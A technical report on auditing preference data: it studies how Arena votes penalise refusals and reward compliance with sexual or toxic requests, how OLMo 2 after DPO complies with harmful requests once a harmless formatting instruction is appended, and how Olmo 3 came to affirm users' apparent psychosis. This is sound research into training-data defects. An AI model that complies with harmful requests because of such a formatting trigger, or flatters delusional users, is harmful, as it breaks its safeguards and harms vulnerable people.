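Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes rank the models on a leaderboard, and developers also train on them as preference pairs. The voters are ordinary users with their own requests, unlike the crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF. When Movva and colleagues analysed the votes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning more than any other feature they found. They then swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the preference pairs and trained a new reward model, which scored responses to unsafe requests very differently.

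### Measurable and expressed preferences

The method, called WIMHF after the paper's title, distinguishes between measurable and expressed preferences in a dataset. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses in a pair, so a vote can provide information about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response people chose.

The candidate responses determine which preferences can be measured, including those of minorities. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a grieving user who wants a response that affirms their faith. If every candidate response is secular, the user's choice can't reveal that preference. They tested 21 language models on everyday prompts, drawing four responses at a time from the same model. On average, only 15% of these sets included a response that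 expressed traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses together and give them diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues used the second approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. Its annotators received the same instructions as PRISM's, but Movva and colleagues found different measurable preferences in the two datasets. PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models, differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

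### From response pairs to named features

The first step is to embed both responses as lists of 1,536 numbers and subtract one from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B.$$

An SAE then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if response A shows it more, negative if response B does, and zero if the feature doesn't distinguish them. Standard SAEs allow only positive values, and in the researchers' tests they tended to use two features for one concept, one for each response.

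Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of seven datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because an embedding is unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

In the second step, a language model names the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description of how the responses differ, such as "refuses user's request". It does this five times with different pairs. For each description, GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs and decides which response fits it better. The researchers keep the description whose results correlate best with the feature's values, and discard the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When they replaced the SAE with principal component analysis, only 4.9 did.

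The third step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices, using a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the responses. Refusals are often short, so without $\ell$, a general preference for longer answers could look like a dislike of refusals. The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, which compares A's predicted chance of winning when A shows the feature more with its chance when B does.

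### How much of the choice the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how much information the 32 features retain by using them to predict which response people chose. The features' average AUC over five datasets was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Chance is 0.5, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

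That average hides large differences between datasets. On Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of features explains nearly everything the reward model learned to predict. On HH-RLHF, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789. The features evidently miss much of what determines the HH-RLHF labels, possibly because the method ignores the prompt, which would help distinguish the helpful subset from the harmless one.

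A second check used the explanations that Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. In a sample of 5,000, a language model judged that 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The 27-point difference is more informative than the 60.4%, since a third of the explanations match features unrelated to the pair.

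Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices. The median rater found all 47 interpretable and 41 of them helpful for understanding what people prefer.

### What Arena voters chose

Some of the Arena features concern caution or sexual content, and their effects aren't entirely consistent with one another.

| Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Prevalence |
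|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Gives explicit or erotic content instead of refusing | +1 | 8% |
| Gives a generic one-sentence refusal | −8 | 4% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

With a drop of 31 points, a refusing response still wins roughly 34.5% of the time against one that doesn't refuse. This estimate relies on Movva and colleagues having assigned the labels A and B at random, so that the two predicted win rates should add up to about 100%. If the feature carries no information in the other 84% of pairs, it predicts the mark with an accuracy of only 0.525 across the whole dataset. As with the flattery pairs, averaging over all pairs makes the effect look much smaller.

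The 16% also includes more than outright refusals. When the researchers had a language model search for explicit refusals, it found them in 8.8% of rows. The rest may contain partial or evasive answers, since a short description rarely captures everything that activates a feature.

The effect is much stronger in the pairs where the feature has its highest values. In most of these, one response refuses a sexual, violent or otherwise toxic request and the other fulfils it, and voters almost always chose the one that fulfils it. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned. Some of their printed examples are clear cases, such as a story that sexualizes an animal. Others are debatable. In one, a model refuses to write an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers, a request many readers would regard as harmless dark humour. Some of the votes are probably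 justified complaints about overcautious models.

People may vote against a refusal because they want the content, or because they dislike being refused. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which users were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Explaining the reason for infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still below satisfaction with false answers. This suggests that a general dislike of refusals explains part of the Arena effect.

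Voters' dislike of refusals can't fully explain why responses that avoided sexual roleplay lost. These responses did just as badly after Movva and colleagues removed every row with an explicit refusal, so some voters apparently wanted the sexual content itself. But the feature for giving erotic content instead of refusing changed the win rate by only one point. Two features with nearly opposite descriptions should have nearly opposite effects. Since these don't, it makes sense to read the underlying pairs before relying on a feature's name.

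### Swapping up to 1,000 labels

To test whether these votes affect training, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena data, starting from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They swapped the labels on the pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained it again. They evaluated both versions on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI. Its safety section has 450 prompts, each with one refusal and three responses that comply. The reward model must score the refusal highest, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

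| Training data | Safety accuracy | Prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arena votes | 8.9% | 40 of 450 |
| 1,000 labels swapped | 46.2% | 208 of 450 |

The first result is well below chance, which means the reward model had learned to prefer compliance with unsafe requests. Swapping 1,000 labels raised accuracy by 37 points. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

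The researchers used Arena releases containing about 240,000 votes before filtering, so 1,000 pairs are roughly 0.4% of the unfiltered votes and a somewhat larger share of the filtered data. In the bad-advice experiments, by contrast, removing the most influential 20% of examples reduced misalignment by only five points. The two studies measured different things in different kinds of model, but part of the difference may be because swapping is a stronger intervention than deletion. After the deletion, the bad-advice data still contained thousands of similar examples and none that taught the opposite.

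Movva and colleagues compared only different numbers of swaps. Training with the 1,000 pairs deleted instead of swapped would show how much of the improvement came from removing bad votes and how much from adding votes for refusal. This matters because the benchmark's safety section doesn't measure excessive caution. A reward model that always gave refusals the highest score would get 100%. The swapped labels could have taught the model to recognize unsafe requests, to favour refusals in general, or both. Testing it on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the safe prompts in XSTest, would help distinguish these possibilities.

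The improved model still scores poorly on safety. Malik and colleagues list a safety score of 93.1% for another reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B. One likely reason for the difference is that the refusal feature is active in 16% of the Arena pairs, so many thousands of votes against refusals remained after the swap.

The experiment also doesn't show what would happen to a chat model. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on their benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with how well it picked the best of 16 responses on a range of general tasks. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well, and reward models with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good chat models.

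Separate evidence suggests that Arena data can make a chat model less safe. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports training a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, and the model trained on Arena data did poorly on safety. No one has tested whether swapping the labels would fix such a model.

### Effects on the leaderboard

The same votes also affect how models rank. Arena converts them into Elo scores, a type of rating from chess. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. When Movva and colleagues swapped the same 1,000 labels and recalculated the scores of 30 models, 16 scores changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

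These models are all old now, but the size of the changes is still informative. A small set of votes can move a ranking this much if the refusals come mostly from a few models. The models that originally ranked higher tended to lose more points, and the researchers suggest that these models refused fewer requests. A developer who wanted a higher rank would therefore have had an incentive to make a model refuse less often.

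The adjusted ranking favors models that refuse, though, because swapping a label gives the refusing model a win even in debatable cases. Leaving those votes out would avoid rewarding unsafe answers without giving refusals extra credit.

### Conflicts between datasets

Arena's votes contradict the labels in datasets that developers collected for safety training. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers a response's win rate by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points. But in the preference data for Tulu 3, an earlier set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, where GPT-4o judged the responses instead of people, fulfilling a request that violates content guidelines raises the win rate by 10 points.

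Each of these features comes from a different SAE, so their effects are only roughly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and used GPT-5-mini to look for them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets: Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on Arena but the largest disadvantage on PRISM. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, but Community Alignment annotators disliked it.

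*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) found a similar conflict with a different method. It tested the rule "choose the response that emphasizes neutrality over providing information". Where the rule applied, it matched 58% of the choices in PRISM but only 41% in Arena.

Developers often combine preference datasets, and a conflict like this can have unintended results when they do. Suppose a mixture contains equal numbers of refusal pairs from Arena and HH-RLHF. The refusal wins in about 34.5% of the Arena pairs and, by the same calculation, about 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs, so it wins in roughly 46% overall. A reward model that treated all refusals alike would learn a slight preference for compliance, which represents neither group. Doubling the Arena data would strengthen that preference, even if the developer added the data only to improve the model's writing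 style.

A more capable reward model might instead learn to distinguish the two sources. Arena and HH-RLHF prompts differ in style and subject, and the responses also differ because they come from different generations of models. The reward model could then favour refusals for requests that look like HH-RLHF conversations and compliance for requests that look like Arena ones. A safety test written in the style of HH-RLHF would miss the problem, much as the standard questions missed the misalignment in models trained on insecure code.

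### A preference that looks like a value

In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, and the feature appears in 13% of pairs. It would be surprising if this were because the annotators don't care about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

Judging from the pairs, a better explanation seems to be that the annotators rejected these responses for not answering the question. In one pair, the user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommends renting or buying second-hand to reduce waste. In another, the user asks for help building a website, and the rejected response gives advice about web hosts that run on renewable energy. The way Zhang and colleagues collected the data probably contributed, because a model that has to write four responses with diverse values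 may bring in environmental values when the user didn't ask for them.

Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. The effect's strength also differed significantly between political groups and between countries, which would be odd if annotators were reacting only to relevance. The regression can't separate the two causes because it measures only correlation. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, since several different sets of rules may explain the same labels equally well.

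Whatever the cause, a reward model that learns to mark down any mention of sustainability may penalize a good answer about reducing household emissions. Movva and colleagues suggest generating new responses to guard against the unwanted association. For example, a developer could add prompts where sustainability matters and collect votes on responses that do and don't discuss it. Deleting or swapping the existing pairs would be a mistake, since most of the annotators' choices were reasonable.

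The SAE can't make this distinction because it receives only the responses. Adding the prompt to the embedding made little difference on average, but on HH-RLHF, features that combined the prompt with the response raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. For an audit, it seems safest to use a feature's description to find pairs, and then to read those pairs with their prompts.

### Paragraphs or lists

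Some minority preferences are legitimate, and formatting provides a clear example. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowers the win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in the dataset. But annotators disagree about it more than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues measured this by allowing the effect of a feature to differ between annotators:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

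Here $\beta_{j,a}$ is annotator $a$'s weight for feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is the average weight across annotators, and $\tau_j$ is the standard deviation between annotators. For paragraphs, the average is −0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.42, almost twice that of the next most divisive feature. The estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs follows from a normal distribution with this average and standard deviation, which has a little under a fifth of its area above zero.

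The 18% is therefore an estimate from the model, not a count of people. If annotators form two distinct camps, the true share could be different. There is better evidence that annotators really do disagree. The researchers split the annotators into random halves and got similar estimates of how much each feature divided them. Preferences about formatting also varied with age, gender and education.

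An ordinary reward model learns the average preference and favours lists for everyone. To test whether personalization would help, Movva and colleagues trained a common model on the less active annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they then adjusted only the weight for paragraphs, using one to 16 of that person's conversations. With 16 conversations, AUC on the person's remaining choices improved by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose responses differed most in formatting helped.

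The gain is statistically significant but small, partly because the feature is active in only 16% of pairs, so a better weight leaves most predictions unchanged. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also reports small average gains from personal information in PRISM, where the available histories are short and estimates for individual people were hard to reproduce. A gain in average AUC may also understate the benefit to the minority, since someone who dislikes lists gets a much better assistant while most people notice no change.

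Movva and colleagues chose to personalize formatting partly because it is low-risk. The same technique could learn that a user dislikes refusals or holds certain political views, and they warn that personalizing beyond such low-risk features could lead users into echo chambers. Because each weight belongs to a named feature, a developer can choose which ones to adjust.

### Small groups and Inverse Constitutional AI

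In an SAE with 32 features and four active per pair, each feature is active in 12.5% of pairs on average. Some are much rarer, such as a PRISM feature for responses that lack substantive information on Israel and Palestine, which appears in 2% of pairs. But a group of that size is not guaranteed its own feature, and the 5,200 flattery pairs described earlier could easily end up inside a broader one such as "expresses affirmation".

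Using more features would help. In Community Alignment, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct features with reliable descriptions from 24 to 72. Movva and colleagues preferred 32 because more features produced more redundancy and did not improve predictions of people's choices. The second reason is weak when the goal is to find minority modes, because a feature that matters in 2% of pairs can barely change an average over all pairs. An auditor looking for small groups should therefore probably accept some redundancy.

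Inverse Constitutional AI, the method from Findeis and colleagues, is even less suited to finding rare groups. A language model reads individual preference pairs and proposes rules that could explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method clusters similar rules, keeps one from each cluster and uses a language model to apply these rules to the dataset. It then ranks the rules by how many more labels they predict correctly than incorrectly. By default, it discards any rule relevant to less than 10% of the data.

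Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's ten strongest features on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features per method, 43 of theirs and 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were statistically significant predictors of people's choices. When they put both sets in the same regression, 34 and 21 were significant. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had eight significant features in the joint regression and theirs had four.

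Inverse Constitutional AI found no rule about unsafe responses on Arena, possibly because of the 10% threshold. Explicit refusals appear in only 8.8% of rows, so a rule about them could miss the threshold even though refusing has the largest effect in the dataset.

The method may be more useful once an auditor has isolated a group, because it needs very little data. Findeis and colleagues applied it to 30 PRISM pairs in which people from one region had preferred a particular model, and to 80 pairs in which people from another region had rejected a different one. The resulting rules suggested that the first group liked concise answers and the second wanted more detail. The researchers had too few pairs to set any aside for testing the rules, so these explanations are best treated as hypotheses to check against new votes.

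## OLMo 2: tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

OLMo 2 is the family of open language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released before Olmo 3. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it complied with them if the user added a formatting instruction. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri traced this change to particular preference pairs. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Xiao and Aranguri swapped the labels on selected pairs, as in the Arena study, and also tried deleting the same pairs. They measured the effect on a chat model, whereas the Arena study used a reward model.

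### A formatting instruction that undoes a refusal

The trigger is a harmless instruction about how to write the answer, such as a word limit or a tone, at the end of a harmful request. Without it, the models refused both before and after DPO. In one example, the DPO model complied in 95% of its responses with the instruction and in none without it. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

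Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. For their main test, they took 120 harmful prompts of this form from it, sampled 100 responses to each, and had GPT-5-mini score the responses.

Ai2's safety tests showed little sign of the problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that during DPO, the 7B model's average safety score fell from 94.6 to 93.7, while its average over all tests rose from 51.4 to 55.9. A developer looking at those figures would have considered the training a success.

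Nobody planted this behaviour, which makes it a more realistic test than most. Researchers usually evaluate such methods on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpretability methods can easily identify hidden behaviours in those models. When a behaviour arises naturally, though, nobody knows which pairs are responsible, so the only way to judge a ranking is to change the data and retrain.

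### How the dataset came to reward compliance

To make each preference pair, Ai2 had several models from a pool of 20 respond to the same prompt, and GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Ai2 used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

None of the four criteria concerns harm. A refusal doesn't do what the user asked, so a response that complies can easily get a higher rating. GPT-4o still preferred the refusal in some pairs, perhaps because it has had safety training. The result also depended on which models wrote the responses, since a pair can train a model to refuse or comply only if one response refuses and the other complies.

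This explains why the model became more compliant, but not why it needed a formatting instruction to comply with harmful requests. DPO may have strongly rewarded following such instructions in general. About a quarter of the prompts listed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* come from instruction-following sources. When a harmful request includes a word limit, the model's tendency to follow the instruction might then outweigh its tendency to refuse. Nobody has tested this by retraining without the instruction-following prompts.

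### From persona vectors to a behaviour vector

The method builds on persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as a difference between two averages. If $P$ is a set of responses that show a trait, $N$ a set that do not, and $a_i$ the activations for response $i$, the vector is

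$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} a_j.$$

Adding $v$ to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The vector can also filter training data. For a training prompt $x$ with response $y$, the projection difference mentioned earlier is

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big],$$

where $y'$ is the model's own response. Because it roughly approximates an influence score, as Kowal and colleagues showed, it should give some indication of what training on the example would do.

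Xiao and Aranguri made two changes. They derived the vector from an observed difference between two versions of a model, so they didn't need to describe a trait. And because each preference pair already contains two responses, they compared the chosen response with the rejected one instead of generating $y'$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a prompt $q$ that the SFT and DPO models answer differently. Run both answers through the SFT model, average the activations over each answer, and subtract: $b_q = a(q, y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(q, y_{\text{SFT}})$.
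2. Average $b_q$ over many such prompts to get the behaviour vector $v$.
3. For each training pair, compute $d_i = a(x_i, y_c) - a(x_i, y_r)$ in the same way, again with the SFT model.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $d_i$.

A high score means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's. A strongly negative score means that the pair trains the model toward the opposite change. Text embeddings could be subtracted in the same way, but the SFT model's activations show how the model that DPO is about to change represents the difference between the responses.

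To find suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept a request only if the DPO model answered harmfully with the instructions but not without them, and the SFT model did not answer harmfully in either case. Only 150 requests (fewer than 2%) passed.

They then added the resulting vector to the SFT model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its answers to the same requests without the instruction hardly changed. The vector therefore captured the conditional behaviour and not just a general willingness to comply.

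### The two ends of the ranking

The highest-ranked pairs score about 0.59. In each of the top five, the chosen response complies with a crude, sexual or insulting request, and the rejected response refuses. In the bottom five, which score as low as −0.63, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies.

Xiao and Aranguri say that many of the top pairs appear to be mislabelled. That description fits most of their examples, which include sexual comedy about captives and the humiliation of a real athlete. But one of the top five prompts asks for a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance, which some developers would allow as satire. The bottom five include a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. That refusal is almost certainly overcautious, so the pairs that oppose the harmful behaviour aren't all good examples either.

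### Deleting and swapping the top 30,000

For each intervention, Xiao and Aranguri changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs and reran DPO from the SFT model. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the unchanged data.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses | Effect on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 pairs (8%) | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap the labels on the same pairs | 78% | Small loss |
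| Delete all pairs with a response from four of the 20 models | 84% | No significant change |

Deleting and swapping pairs both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests in XSTest. Deletion had no noticeable effect on instruction-following.

Deletion worked much better here than in the bad-advice experiments, probably in part because the OLMo 2 dataset also contains pairs that reward refusal. These have more effect once many of the pairs that reward compliance are gone.

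Swapping reverses a pair's gradient, so it would be twice as effective as deletion if the effect were proportional to the change in the total gradient. Swapping left 22% of the original behaviour and deletion left 37%, so the extra benefit was much smaller than a doubling, and it came with a loss in mathematics. For a developer who isn't sure that the labels are wrong, deletion seems the safer choice.

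### Tracing the problem to the models that wrote the responses

Ai2 recorded which model wrote each response, so Xiao and Aranguri could also look for the behaviour's source among the 20 models. For each model, they calculated the percentage of its chosen responses that appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then deleted every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest percentages.

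They tried this with four rankings, and each gave a different set of four models. The most effective set, which produced the 84% reduction, came from a variant of the probe. The variant compares each training pair with all 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the highest similarity, instead of averaging the vectors. This can find a pair that closely matches one form of the behaviour but not the average.

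The 84% figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. It is the best of four attempts, judged best on the same 120 prompts that produced the figure. Dropping four models also removes far more data than deleting 30,000 pairs. If all 20 models had supplied chosen and rejected responses equally often, about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000, would contain a response from at least one of the four. The actual number depends on how often GPT-4o preferred each model's responses.

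Still, provenance is useful in an audit. A group of examples that looks like many unrelated topics in an embedding may have been written by a single model. A developer who finds such a group can replace that model in the pool and generate new responses to the same prompts, which would keep prompts that would be lost if the examples were deleted.

### An AI judge and LESS as alternatives

Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe with two other ways to rank the pairs. One used an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, to rate the toxicity of both responses from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, from most to least. A version of the judge that also considered whether the response followed instructions worked no better.

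The other alternative was LESS, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, developed to select instruction data for a particular skill. Like TracIn, it compares the gradients of training examples with the gradients of examples that show the desired behaviour. Its score for a training example $z$ and a target example $z'$ is

$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z; \theta_i)\big).$$

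Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters after the $i$-th pass through a small sample of the data, $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass, and $\Gamma$ is the update that the Adam optimizer would make for $z$. Most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales each gradient using earlier ones, so the raw gradient would poorly predict how training changes the parameters. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, and the cosine prevents them from dominating the ranking.

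Xia and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by doing the preliminary training with LoRA on 5% of the data and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. Xiao and Aranguri adapted LESS to preference data by using the DPO loss. Their targets were the same 150 prompts, each with a harmful response marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected.

The best method depended on how many pairs were removed. The judge and LESS both reduced harmful responses more than the probe did with 3,000 deletions, but the probe reduced them most with 30,000. This may be because the judge ranks the most toxic pairs first, and few pairs after those differ clearly in toxicity. Most of the dataset has nothing to do with toxicity, so the order of the remaining pairs is nearly arbitrary. A developer who wants to delete as little data as possible might therefore do better with the judge.

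Scoring the dataset with the probe cost about $30 in processor time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures leave out the cost of building the probe. Finding the 150 prompts involved sampling 100 responses from each of two models to 8,000 requests, both with and without formatting instructions, for a total of 3.2 million responses. GPT-5-mini had to score all of them, more than four times the 756,000 responses in the preference dataset. A smaller search might have been enough, but for a single behaviour, the judge may well have been cheaper overall.

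A developer who wants to investigate several behaviours can compute the vectors for the training pairs once, because they don't depend on the behaviour. Comparing them with a new behaviour vector then takes almost no computation. The stored gradients in LESS can be reused in the same way, but a judge has to read the whole dataset again with new instructions.

The methods rank differently in other experiments. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, trained a model on the mixture, and used several methods to choose 6,000 examples for removal. The model trained on the full mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Random removal lowered this to 13.9%, a method based on Goodfire's to 6.1%, and an AI judge to zero. The judge probably succeeded because risky financial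 advice is easy to recognize from the text.

Rosser and Lee found much less benefit when they tried to remove ordinary habits that a model had acquired in SFT, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked a sample of 25,000 examples from Olmo 3's instruction data and deleted the top 10% or 25%. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random, whichever ranking method they used. Refusal was the main exception. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model already associated the other habits with being an assistant, so almost any assistant data would bring them out. Data filtering may therefore have worked on OLMo 2 mostly because the behavior involved refusal, although differences between SFT and DPO could also have played a part.

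### Two opposed groups on the same subject

The ranking requires a known behaviour, and Xiao and Aranguri had one only because they noticed the unusual format of some prompts. They also tried searching without specifying a behaviour in advance. They computed behaviour vectors for random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and difference vectors for random training pairs. The cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors form a matrix with a row for each test prompt and a column for each training pair.

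They reordered the rows and columns with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. At each step, it merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups. For groups of $n_A$ and $n_B$ members with centres $c_A$ and $c_B$, the increase is

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2.$$

On this matrix, the method groups training pairs that match the same test prompts, even when the pairs are about different subjects. The reordered matrix then shows blocks of high or low similarity, each linking a change in behaviour to a set of pairs. One block concerned formatting, and another longer greetings.

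Two further clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. In one cluster's training pairs, the chosen responses complied and the rejected ones refused, while the other cluster's pairs were the reverse.

Clustering by topic would merge these groups because their prompts cover the same subjects. Their difference vectors point in roughly opposite directions, so clustering on those vectors keeps the groups separate.

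Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs about harmful requests, of which 6,000 reward compliance and 4,000 reward refusal. If the typical difference vector is $u$ in the larger group and $-u$ in the smaller one, the average over the whole topic is $0.6u - 0.4u = 0.2u$. A summary of the topic would therefore show a preference for compliance only one fifth as strong as the one within the larger group. Deleting the whole topic would remove that preference, but also the 4,000 examples of refusal. Deleting only the compliance group would keep those 4,000 examples, and swapping the group's labels instead would make all 10,000 pairs reward refusal.

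It is also unclear why the model learned from one group and not the other. *Where do LLM values come from* (2026) applies the same method to Olmo 3, which became more willing after DPO to affirm a user's apparent psychosis. As with OLMo 2, the top pair rewarded compliance and the bottom pair rewarded refusal. The paper's objection to attribution in general is that every behaviour has a highest-scoring example, and the score doesn't explain why the opposing examples failed to prevent the behaviour. The test prompt may resemble the compliance pairs more closely, or the model may have learned a broader tendency to help.

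The opposing pairs do have some effect, according to another experiment in that work. Training Olmo 3's SFT model with DPO on HH-RLHF's helpful subset made it less safe. Training on only the less safe half of the pairs made it less safe still, despite the smaller dataset, which suggests that the other half had limited the change. In OLMo 2, the refusal pairs may likewise have prevented a larger increase in compliance.

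Xiao and Aranguri don't claim their clustering would have identified the formatting trigger on its own. The clusters mixed harmful requests that had formatting instructions with others that didn't, so an analyst would have learned that the model had become more compliant, but not what triggered the compliance. The method also needs a model that has already gone through DPO, while Goodfire's later work on Olmo 3's preference data, described in Ai2 (2026), doesn't need one.

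### Is the top 8% a minority mode?

The 30,000 pairs aren't a minority mode just because they rank in the top 8%, since every ranking has a top 8%, even when no pair in the dataset is related to the behaviour. Their share is small enough for a minority mode, and the highest-scoring pairs have a clear direction. The coherence of the whole slice is less certain, because pairs near the cutoff may have little in common with the top five.

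The unsupervised search is the best evidence that a mode exists, because it used neither the 150 prompts nor the ranking and still found a group of pairs that reward compliance. Retraining without the slice removed most of the behaviour, so the slice contains pairs that contribute to it.

Neither result shows where the mode ends. Xiao and Aranguri tested cuts at 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000, round numbers that don't match any reported gap in the scores. The probe's largest reduction came at the largest cut and still left 37% of the behaviour, so some of the responsible pairs may rank below 30,000. Some pairs above the cut could also be irrelevant. The activations of OLMo 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. A score of 0.1 would be far above that level, but it might only mean that the chosen response, like the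 DPO model's answers, is longer or follows a format more closely.

The slice probably consists of a core of pairs that reward compliance over refusal, followed by a tail in which such pairs gradually become rarer. A developer could estimate the size of the core by reading random pairs from different parts of the ranking and recording how often a compliant response beats a refusal. Retraining with one band of 5,000 pairs removed at a time would take more compute but would test each band's effect directly. If deleting the pairs ranked 25,001 to 30,000 changed the model no more than deleting 5,000 random ones, the cutoff at 30,000 would include too many pairs.

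## Dolci: predicting learned behaviours from clusters before training

Dolci is the public collection of instruction data and preference pairs that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. In June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues clustered its 259,922 preference pairs and predicted which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken. Their audit needs neither a known behaviour nor a finished DPO run, so it can find groups that nobody thought to look for. Xiao and Aranguri, by contrast, started from a behaviour they had already noticed in OLMo 2.

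The researchers work for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the results. Goodfire's post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says the company is building the method into its product Silico, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes as a research agent that costs $1,000 a month. Other researchers can check the findings because Ai2 publishes the data, the training recipes and the intermediate models. Ai2's article about the audit repeats the main findings but adds no independent test.

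### Reading the data through the model

The audit analyses the pairs in two ways, one based on prompts and the other on responses, and both use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's instruction data and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its internal states. They then ran every prompt and both responses through the model and recorded which features were active on which tokens. The features accounted for about 83% of the variation in the model's states on the preference data, so some information is lost before either analysis begins.

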